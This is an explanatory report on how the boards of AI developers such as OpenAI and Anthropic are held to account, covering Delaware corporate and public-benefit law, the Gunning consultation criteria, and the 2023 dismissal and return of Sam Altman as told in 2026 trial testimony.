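# Board accountability at companies developing advanced AI: who must be consulted on major decisions, and who holds the board to account

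## What it means to be consulted, and to whom a board answers

Board accountability concerns who can question, block or replace an organisation's directors, and by what means. In most large companies, shareholders elect the board and can vote it out. Some developers of advanced AI chose other arrangements. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the legal scholar Lévesque (2026) finds that such structures share the premise that AI matters too much to society to be left to corporate incentives alone. They also give investors less control over the board than shareholders usually have. This raises the questions of whom the directors must consult before a major decision and who can act if they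 consult nobody.

In May 2026, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told a jury in Oakland, California, that a member of OpenAI's board should have contacted him before the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 17 November 2023. He said Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. A strategic partner here means an investor that is also a main supplier, customer or distributor.

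Nadella's "should have" could mean that the law required the call, that a contract between the two companies required it, or that any partner with $13 billion at stake would expect it. A court can set aside a board's act that breaches a statute, and it can award damages or make an order for breach of contract. If the call was only expected, the partner has no remedy beyond the leverage it already has. Reporting at the time suggested that Microsoft had only an expectation. It had no seat on the board, and Karen Brenner of New York University said the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally" (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*).

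### From notice to the power to remove directors

People use "consulted" for anything from a courtesy call to a veto, so it helps to rank the possibilities from weakest to strongest.

- Notice means learning of a decision, before or after the board takes it, with no right to influence it. Microsoft got notice in 2023: Nadella heard of Altman's dismissal about a minute before the public did.
- A board observer may attend meetings and see the papers but has no vote. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, observes the board of OpenAI Group, the company that runs OpenAI's business, on these terms, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.
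- Consultation means that the decision-maker asks for a view before the decision is final, and must consider the view but need not follow it. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic puts it.
- A consent right, also called a veto or approval right, lets its holder block a decision by refusing approval. The Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of an OpenAI model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring.
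- The power to elect or remove directors lets its holder change who decides. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace any of them at any time.

These powers are listed in order of formal strength, but someone with a strong power may lack the weaker ones. For example, a body that elects directors may not be told of their decisions before the public is. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the lawyers who designed Anthropic's Trust addressed this by giving it advance notice of certain key actions as well as a vote on directors.

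The strongest power, removing directors, is indirect. Anthropic's Trust can remove the directors it elects, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees objected to a product launch, they would have to replace directors and wait for the new ones to act. A consent right works faster, but only for the decisions it covers and only if its holder hears of them in time.

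Consent rights also have a legal limit. A board that promises an investor too many of them may give away authority that Delaware law reserves to directors. When statute and market practice conflicted in the 2024 *Moelis* case, Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in favour of the statute. The state's legislature later amended the law.

### A test for real consultation

Consultation is the hardest item on the scale to verify, because someone who has already decided can still go through the motions of asking. English public law has a test for this. It goes back to *Gunning*, a case of 1985 in which a London council had consulted on one set of proposals and then adopted a different set. Objectors asked the High Court to quash the result. Their barrister, Stephen Sedley, put forward four requirements without which he said consultation would have no sensible content,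 as the Court of Appeal recounted in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023). They are now known as the Gunning criteria:

1. The authority asks for views while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It gives enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond.
3. It allows adequate time for them to do so.
4. It takes the responses conscientiously into account before it decides.

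The UK Supreme Court endorsed the criteria in 2014 in a dispute over council tax, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. According to the Legal Action Group, a British legal publisher and charity, the criteria apply even when a public authority consults without having a duty to, and a court can usually quash a decision based on a consultation that failed to meet them. How much an authority must do to meet them depends on the circumstances.

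The Gunning criteria do not bind companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and no Delaware court would undo a board's decision because the directors ignored them. This report uses them only to judge whether a board consulted someone. They are useful for this because they replace an argument about courtesy with four questions of fact. The call Microsoft received one minute before the public announcement fails the first criterion because the board had already decided, so Microsoft received only notice.

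A board can also fail the test without having done wrong. A council loses little by publishing a plan to close a school, but directors considering dismissing a chief executive may have good reason for secrecy, especially from a business partner who works closely with that executive and might warn him. The criteria can establish whether consultation took place, but whether the board owed it to anyone depends on the law and the contracts.

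### Upwards to the board, outwards to the investor

Two separate complaints about consultation recur in OpenAI's history: that management did not consult the board, and that the board did not consult an investor.

Executives get their authority from the board, so a chief executive who settles a major matter without telling the directors is making a decision that belongs to them. Directors serve part-time and learn most of what they know about the business from the people they oversee. Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, but this arrangement works only if the reports are candid. Former OpenAI directors testified at the 2026 trial that they had removed Altman over concerns about his honesty and candour, and over his "resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies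 About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Nadella's complaint was about how the board dealt with Microsoft, an outsider. An investor has no general right to a say in who runs the company. It can negotiate for one, in a contract or in the company's charter, and most large investors in private companies do. Brenner found it unusual that OpenAI's backers had supplied so much capital without gaining some degree of control or oversight. But a board does not owe an investor a say that the investor never secured, however much it invested. One can consistently think that Altman owed his directors more information and that the directors owed Microsoft none.

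### What directors do, and for whom

Most of the companies in this report are organized under the law of Delaware, which governs a large share of American corporations. Under section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages a corporation's business and affairs or directs their management, unless the statute or the corporation's charter provides otherwise. In practice, directors appoint the senior officers, approve the largest decisions and oversee the rest. By default, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides.

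Stockholders must approve some major transactions. Otherwise the board decides, and it owes fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. The duty of care requires, roughly, that directors inform themselves before they act, and the duty of loyalty requires that they put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to the decision of directors who do both, even when it turns out badly.

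In an ordinary corporation, the board's purpose is to raise the company's long-term value for its stockholders. Delaware decisions quoted in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) let directors look after employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. Stockholders who think the board is failing can replace it. Under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove any director, with or without cause. But if the charter lets one class of shares elect certain directors, only that class can vote to remove them without cause. Anthropic's Trust holds such a class.

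A charity has no stockholders, and OpenAI began as one in 2015, organized as a Delaware nonstock corporation. Section 141(j) of Delaware's corporation law gives the board of a nonstock corporation much the same authority as any other board, and the charity's members, if it has any, take the place of stockholders. Where there are no members, as at OpenAI, the sitting directors choose their successors. They owe their duties to the charity and its purpose, and no investor can vote them out.

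Because a charity has no owner to complain, the state's attorney general, who acts for the public, is mainly responsible for policing it. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, objecting to OpenAI's plans to change its structure. OpenAI also sent him its reply, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both now public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company with stockholders. Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's charter must name at least one public benefit. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under section 365(a), the directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the best interests of the people whom the company's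 conduct materially affects.

Few people can enforce this broad duty. Under section 365(b), the directors owe no duty to the people affected or to anyone else with an interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over how the directors balance the competing interests, and section 367 requires them to hold at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough where that is less than 2%.

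The difference between the two thresholds is very large for companies of this size. OpenAI is unlisted, and when it reorganised in October 2025 the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, so a 2% holding was worth about $10 billion. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83 a share, or about $1.1 trillion for all outstanding shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, a stockholder would have needed about $22 billion of stock to bring such a claim before the listing, but only about 24,000 shares afterwards. Section 367 counts shares owned and does not mention votes, so on its wording an investor without a vote could qualify.

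Stockholders who can sue a public benefit corporation (PBC) must still show that its directors breached a duty. Delaware created the PBC in 2013, and its Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of a PBC's directors on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*. MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, had accepted money from two existing lenders on terms that could raise their combined ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee of independent directors that had approved the deal. In an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) explains that the court held that a PBC's directors have no such duty, because they must also weigh interests other than the stockholders'.

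The court then dismissed the claims under a safe harbour in section 365(b). A director meets the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested. Greco and Guarnera note that they had attacked its search for a better offer but had not challenged how it balanced the remaining interests. Nobody has yet tested the opposite complaint, that a board gave the public benefit too little weight. A stockholder who made it would face the same safe harbour. Even if the stockholder won, the directors might owe no damages, since section 365(c) allows a charter to exempt them from damages for failing to balance the interests if they had no conflict of interest.

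The PBC form lets directors put a mission ahead of profit in a given decision but does little to make them do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone but stockholders, which is part of the company's case for having a trust. OpenAI's earlier structure was stricter on paper. Until 2025, the operating agreement of its for-profit company placed the duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit, as Not For Private Gain pointed out when it opposed the change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware restored part of this priority by agreement, so OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security matters.

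Reporting duties also differ between statute and agreement. Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement on the public benefit at least every two years, but the company need not share it with anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it. OpenAI Group must publish a report every year because the attorneys general asked for one.

### Who can act against a board

Whoever elects the directors has the most direct control over a board, but that control is only about as effective as the elector is independent. OpenAI Group's directors answer to the Foundation, but every Foundation director except Kolter also sits on the Group's board. The agreements with the attorneys general called for a second Foundation director who is not on the Group's board within a year of the reorganisation. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had yet to name one. If the Foundation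 wanted to remove the Group's board, nearly all the people voting would be voting on themselves. Anthropic's trustees are more distant from its board and depend more on what the company tells them.

Courts act only when someone with standing, the legal right to bring the claim, sues. In Delaware, they look harder at how directors reached a decision than at whether it was wise. An attorney general does not need shares to act over a charity's assets. The office can investigate, sue or set conditions for not opposing a transaction, and the two offices involved with OpenAI won 20 concessions from it. They have this power over OpenAI because it began as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so it has no comparable supervisor.

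Investors can vote if their shares allow it, sue if they hold enough shares, and refuse to provide more money. In 2023 Microsoft had stronger leverage than any of these because it supplied the computing power that ran OpenAI's products. Confino judged that threatening to withhold this computing power gave Microsoft more leverage than withdrawing funds.

Employees usually have no formal say, but they can leave. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 staff signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. They had no legal power over the board, but they reversed its decision to dismiss him. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that Altman was back four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had voted for it were on their way out.

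Lévesque concludes from the record of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that, whatever their legal form, the companies settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. The events of 2023 fit that view. Kolter's 2026 testimony is some evidence against it. He said that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no resistance. OpenAI has not disclosed the reasons for the delays or what they cost, so it is hard to say whether the committee has yet obstructed anything the company badly wanted.

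The table sets out the formal position at the two companies. The entries on Anthropic's shares are based on summaries of its 2026 prospectus by The Tech Portal and NDTV Profit.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Operating company | OpenAI Group, a PBC; unlisted | Anthropic, a PBC; on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 |
| Body that elects most or all directors | OpenAI Foundation, a charity: all directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust: four of seven |
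| Who elects the rest | Nobody; the Foundation appoints them all | Stockholders, with 50.1% of the vote in the co-founders' hands |
| Who chooses the members of the electing body | The Foundation's sitting directors | The sitting trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
| Strategic partners | Microsoft: about 27% of the shares in October 2025, no power to appoint directors | Special class of shares with no general vote |
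| Holding needed to sue over the balance of interests | 2% of the shares | Shares worth $2 million |

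## OpenAI's board and the decisions it was not told about, 2022 to 2023

Microsoft later had reason to complain that OpenAI's board had left it out, but some board members already had a similar complaint about Sam Altman, the chief executive. Three of them testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, joined the board in late 2021. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined in 2018. Shivon Zilis, who has worked for several of Musk's companies, served from 2020 to 2023. They said the directors learned of a product launch, missing safety approvals and some of Altman's own interests late or by chance, or were given a false account of them.

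Toner, McCauley and Zilis are not neutral witnesses. Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and left the board when he came back, and Zilis has four children with Musk. Altman rejects their description of him. DW reported that when Musk's lawyer asked him whether he had misled people in business, he answered "I do not think so". The board also included Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, so when former directors say that nobody told the board, they mean the directors who did not work at the company.

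### What officers owe a board

The outside directors had other jobs and no staff of their own. Zilis described working 80 to 100 hours a week at Musk's companies, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. Toner called the chief executive the board's "main source of information about the company" in a 2024 podcast interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. According to Piedmont Exedra's report of her testimony, McCauley believed OpenAI's structure could resist investor pressure but needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed.

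Delaware law responds to this dependence by placing duties on officers. In *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), the state's Supreme Court held that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020) concerned a chief executive who negotiated a merger without telling his board about a proposal that could have greatly raised his pay. The court let the claim against him go ahead because an officer must disclose facts important enough to bear on the directors' decision. In January 2023, in litigation over McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Laster ruled that officers must also watch for signs of trouble in their own area and report them upwards. They are liable for failing to do so only if they acted in bad faith.

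Those companies were businesses, but the Delaware Supreme Court had applied corporate fiduciary standards to a charity's directors in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). A chief executive in Altman's position therefore had a duty not to deceive his board, to disclose what mattered to a decision before it, and to pass on serious warnings. He did not have to report everything, and no general rule entitled the directors to hear about each new product. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets directors inspect the company's records, but this is little help to directors who do not know there is something to look for.

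### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In the 2024 interview, Toner said that the board was not told in advance and learned of the launch on Twitter. She repeated this in a recorded deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that she had found out from screenshots and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

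Zilis testified the same day that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the launch going ahead "without any semblance of board communication". This was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside the company. She had left the board before he was dismissed, and that day she texted him that she had no idea what was going on. If she remembers correctly, the directors objected months before the dismissal, when they did not yet have to justify it. But OpenAI's lawyer pointed out several differences between her answers in court and those in her deposition.

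Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board after Altman's return, and his fellow director Larry Summers wrote the company's reply in *The Economist* in May 2024. They explained why the ChatGPT launch had seemed unimportant and did not dispute that the directors had heard nothing about it. They recalled that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. Readers quoted the reply at length in the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post on the dispute, *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks* (2024).

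Mowshowitz is a critic of Altman but accepts much of this. He writes that the launch was quiet and that nobody foresaw the reaction. If not telling the board were the only problem, he would call it a serious failure of process but "not that big a deal". The model's age is only part of the answer, though, because wider access can change the risks of even an old model. GPT-3.5 had been available mainly to software developers, while ChatGPT was free to anyone with a web browser.

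Toner and Zilis complained that they had not been given notice of the launch, which an email the week before would have provided. A defender of Altman could point out that most companies' boards do not approve product launches, but this would not answer the complaint, because the directors had not claimed a right of approval. OpenAI also had no obvious reason for secrecy, since directors have a duty to keep the company's confidences.

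Even so, failing to tell the board about ChatGPT's launch was probably not a breach of duty in itself. The board was not facing a decision that depended on the launch, and nobody has shown that Altman thought ChatGPT was dangerous and hid this from the directors. They expected, with good reason, to be told of such a launch, but they did not clearly have a legal right to be. Toner's own case relies on many incidents taken together. She said Altman could always offer an innocuous explanation for any single one.

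### GPT-4 and the safety reviews

The incidents over GPT-4, the more capable model that followed GPT-3.5, are harder to explain away because they involved a safety check that OpenAI had itself adopted. In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, a committee separate from the board of directors, to review models before release. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had agreed capability thresholds, and that a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in a further product. No statute required this procedure, but it gave the directors something specific to ask about.

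In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* (2025) summarises this account from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. The directors should have been told which enhancement the committee had approved and what OpenAI planned to do about the other two.

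Because Altman did brief the board on this occasion, it makes a better test of the Gunning criteria for real consultation than the launch of ChatGPT does:

1. *Formative stage.* GPT-4 did not reach the general public until March 2023, so OpenAI could probably still have held the enhancements back. The briefing may have met this criterion.
2. *Enough information.* The briefing failed here. Approval by specialists is just the kind of fact that persuades a director without technical training to ask no more questions, and for two of the three enhancements it was false.
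3. *Adequate time.* The directors may have had weeks, but they had no reason to use them.
4. *Conscientious consideration.* Altman had no objections to consider, because his report had removed the most obvious ground for raising any.

Hagey's account leaves open whether Altman asked for the directors' views or only notified them, and it is not clear that he owed them more than notice. But an officer who chooses to brief a board must do so truthfully, whether or not he had to consult it. The inaccurate briefing also left the directors in a worse position than if he had told them nothing. After ChatGPT they could complain that nobody had told them, but if they did not object to the enhancements after being briefed, they would have appeared to approve them.

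In the second incident, Microsoft quietly started testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in a *New York Times* article reprinted by the NZ Herald. Hagey reports that the test used GPT-4, that the joint committee had not approved it, and that Altman did not tell the board. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025) reports that the test was GPT-4's first deployment outside OpenAI's controlled environment and that the independent directors heard of it informally.

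Microsoft ran the test, so Altman's responsibility depends on what he knew and when, which these accounts do not establish. If he knew that OpenAI's largest partner had bypassed the joint committee, that was the kind of warning an officer should pass to the board. If he did not know, the procedure was at fault, because it let a partner deploy OpenAI's most advanced model without the chief executive hearing of it. Either way, the directors needed to know promptly what Microsoft had released, to whom, and whether the test would continue, but they had no reliable channel for getting that information from the committee.

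The third incident took place shortly before the dismissal, in November 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and updated version of GPT-4, without a review by the joint committee. Toner testified that Altman had told the board the release did not need one. According to a news report carried by Sarkari Forms, McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal department had told him no review was necessary. That report places the launch in India, which seems to be a confusion with the Bing test a year earlier. Toner described the two as separate incidents in her testimony.

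Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described something very similar. Altman had once incorrectly told her that the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the committee, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and in 2023 she pressed the board to justify removing him, Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. That support for Altman gives her evidence some weight, although she now runs a rival company.

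The directors' complaint was about Altman's claim that the company's lawyers considered GPT-4 Turbo exempt from review. A board told this will usually stop asking questions, but if the chief executive gives only his own opinion, it may want to know who else agrees. If the lawyers had given no such advice, Altman had misinformed the board, even if he was right that the model needed no review. He may have been right about that. The committee had already examined GPT-4, and because the companies' thresholds concerned capability, they could reasonably have exempted a revised version.

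David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, took a similar view. He testified that if Altman had released the model without a review and falsely said that none was required, a board could not accept that conduct even if the model proved safe. "What matters is the process issue," he said, as quoted in *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026). He estimated that he had earned at least $300,000 for his work on the case. His opinion was also conditional, so it cannot help establish what Altman actually said.

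### The chief executive's own interests

An officer's legal duty to inform the board is strictest where the officer has a personal interest, because directors cannot allow for a conflict they do not know about. The OpenAI Startup Fund was a $175 million venture fund that carried the company's name. According to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which also draws on Hagey's book, a director learned by chance in the summer of 2023 that the fund was apparently not paying out to the investors it was meant for. The board learned only months later that Altman owned the fund himself. Toner said that Altman had meanwhile been presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

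Altman answered, in Hagey's account, that he did not benefit from the fund. If he took none of its profits, his conflict of interest was smaller than his ownership suggests. But he could still have influenced which young companies received money under OpenAI's name, and the directors needed to know that to judge his independence. They should have heard who owned the fund, who would receive its profits and why OpenAI had arranged it that way, preferably before the fund made its first investment.

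The board was better informed about Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. When OpenAI considered a large agreement to buy energy from Helion, the two men disclosed their interests and did not vote. Zilis disliked the proposal, which she called a "major bet on a speculative technology", but she knew about the conflict of interest when she formed that view, and the directors with no stake in Helion could have refused the deal. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stepped aside from decisions where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice. His testimony fits the handling of Helion but not the directors' account of the Startup Fund.

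### What OpenAI's review settled

OpenAI's broader defence relies on a review of Altman's dismissal by WilmerHale, a law firm the new board hired. The firm interviewed dozens of people, examined more than 30,000 documents, and found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that Taylor's board also said it had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact.

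Neither point rebuts the former directors' criticisms. As Mowshowitz noticed, WilmerHale's list omits statements to the board itself, which were the core of Toner's complaint. Altman's candour towards the directors who took over after his return is also weak evidence of how he treated their predecessors, because by then he knew that a board was willing to dismiss him.

According to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". One reader of Mowshowitz's post inferred that the firm had found no proof that Altman lied to the board, since lies would surely have required his dismissal. That is possible, but the wording also fits a finding that the directors had reasonable grounds to dismiss him and were not required to. Outsiders cannot tell which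 reading is right because OpenAI did not release the full report. Toner and McCauley complained about this at the time.

At the trial, Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had written a memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). He later signed the letter calling for Altman's return without retracting the memo, and testified that he signed to save the company from destruction.

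There is strong evidence that the outside directors often lacked information they needed. The evidence that Altman meant to deceive them is weaker. Most of the evidence on both points comes from people who had fallen out with him.

### Which decisions are major, and who decides

Toner, Taylor and Summers disagreed about how much the launch of ChatGPT mattered, but none of them cited a rule on which launches the board had to be told about. Without such a rule, the chief executive decides what counts as major by choosing what to tell the directors, who can object only to what they know about. OpenAI's directors learned of several matters by luck, and it is not known how many others they missed.

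The board could have changed this by resolving in advance that certain matters must come to it, but those matters are hard to define. A threshold based on cost or technical novelty would have missed ChatGPT, which used an existing model. So would a threshold based on expected importance, because the people launching ChatGPT did not expect much from it.

It is safer to use easily checked facts to define which matters the board must be told about. A board could require notice whenever the company opens a product to the general public, lets a partner deploy an unreleased model, skips a safety review, or does business in which an officer has an interest. Such a list would have covered ChatGPT, the test in India, GPT-4 Turbo and the Startup Fund without requiring anyone to predict their importance, and it would have left the decisions with management. It would not have prevented a false report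 like the one about the three enhancements. To prevent that, the directors would have needed to hear from the committee directly.

Delaware's courts hold directors partly responsible for such arrangements. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a stockholder sued the board of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The directors had no regular system for learning of food safety problems. Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim proceed because directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business. For OpenAI, a charity founded to develop AI safely, the results of safety reviews are an obvious equivalent. Toner said that the directors had been trying to set up better structures and processes. But until late 2023 they still depended on Altman for much of what they knew about the reviews.

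In December 2023, after Altman's dismissal and return, OpenAI published a policy that made some of this reporting routine. A team studying the dangers of new models would report every month to an internal advisory group, which would send recommendations to Altman and the board, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. Altman and his managers would decide whether to release a model, but the board could overrule them, as the Safety and Security Committee can today. The policy gave the directors a regular source of information besides the chief executive, although the people writing the reports still worked for him.

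## OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman without consulting Microsoft, November 2023

In the autumn of 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors concluded that they could no longer rely on what Sam Altman told them. They dismissed him as chief executive on Friday 17 November without consulting Microsoft. By the following Tuesday night, OpenAI had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were leaving the board. The directors gave way because almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered to hire them, not because a court ordered it.

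### How four directors reached the decision

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said the idea became feasible only after several directors left in quick succession. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The six remaining members were Altman, Sutskever, Greg Brockman and three independent directors: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

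Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever raised serious concerns about Altman's honesty, as Robertson and colleagues reported from the trial. In a 2024 interview transcribed by Transformer, she said that two executives described their dealings with Altman to the directors in October and sent supporting screenshots. She added that Altman began lying to other directors late that month to push her off the board because he disliked a research paper she had co-written, which seemed to favour OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Sutskever also thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. His position makes it harder to explain the later vote against Altman as one faction protecting its members.

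The independent directors had asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo. He sent it only to the three of them, in a disappearing email, because he believed that Altman would otherwise find a way to stop the discussions. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo named other people who could speak to the incidents, but Sutskever did not interview them, and he did not remember the directors discussing whether to do so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

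On 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Piedmont Exedra reports that the vote was 4–0. Neither Altman nor the board's chair, Brockman, took part in the vote or knew about it.

Four votes out of six is a majority of the whole board, which is all Delaware's default rules require. Schizer, Musk's expert witness, testified at the 2026 trial that choosing and assessing the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs. He thought it proper for a board to dismiss a chief executive who was not advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. Microsoft's contract let it block certain "major decisions", such as a merger, but it had no vote on the board. Jones (2023) wrote in *After being blindsided by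 Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* that the directors "didn't technically need to notify investors".

### The announcement and the unanswered question

The directors told Murati of their decision on the evening of 16 November, which gave her less than a day to prepare to run the company. The next day, she telephoned Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Scott wrote to colleagues that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck". The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit, reported that she called 10 to 15 minutes before Altman himself heard. Reports in 2023 had given Microsoft only one minute's warning, but in both accounts the directors had already signed the decision to remove Altman before Microsoft was told.

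The directors told Altman of his removal at noon Pacific time, and OpenAI published the news immediately. Altman testified that he warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos. "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it," he recalled saying, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. The directors replied that it was too late to stop.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) attributed the decision to "a deliberative review process". It said the board removed Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors' work, but it gave no example. It also said that Brockman would give up the chair but remain president. The directors removed Brockman only from the board, though some later reports describe him as fired. He resigned from the company within hours.

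The directors' statement showed that they distrusted Altman, but not whether anything was wrong with OpenAI's accounts, products or security. Nadella testified that Microsoft's initial concern was whether there had been financial misconduct, fraud, a security risk or an ethical violation, The American Bazaar reported. When he spoke to the directors after the dismissal, he asked what had prompted the phrase about candour. He told the court that "they could have explained to me what are the incidents", according to a CNBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. He never received an answer and came to suspect jealousy or poor communication.

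The directors had incidents they could have described. Toner has said that people at OpenAI feared retaliation, so the directors may have kept quiet to protect the executives who had confided in them. Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots, was by then running the company. According to Toner, Murati "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" that her conversations with the board had contributed to Altman's dismissal.

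Protecting sources does not fully explain the directors' silence. They knew first-hand, for example, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and they could have told Nadella this without exposing anyone. They also no longer had to keep the decision secret, because Altman now knew. Their refusal to explain themselves after noon on 17 November is the hardest of their choices that week to defend.

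### From dismissal to return in four days

Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning that he had an idea. By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and could file them as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that taking in OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, because it would have to match their pay and the shares OpenAI had promised them. "We wanted to hang on to the band," Nadella said, as Courthouse News reported. He testified that he wanted to stop the staff from starting a new company or joining a competitor.

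Sutskever recalled that, over the weekend after Altman's dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Microsoft's contract let it block a merger, so the directors probably could not have completed this one without its approval, although they could dismiss Altman without it.

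On Sunday the directors publicly stood by the dismissal, calling it "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". They also replaced Murati, who by then wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

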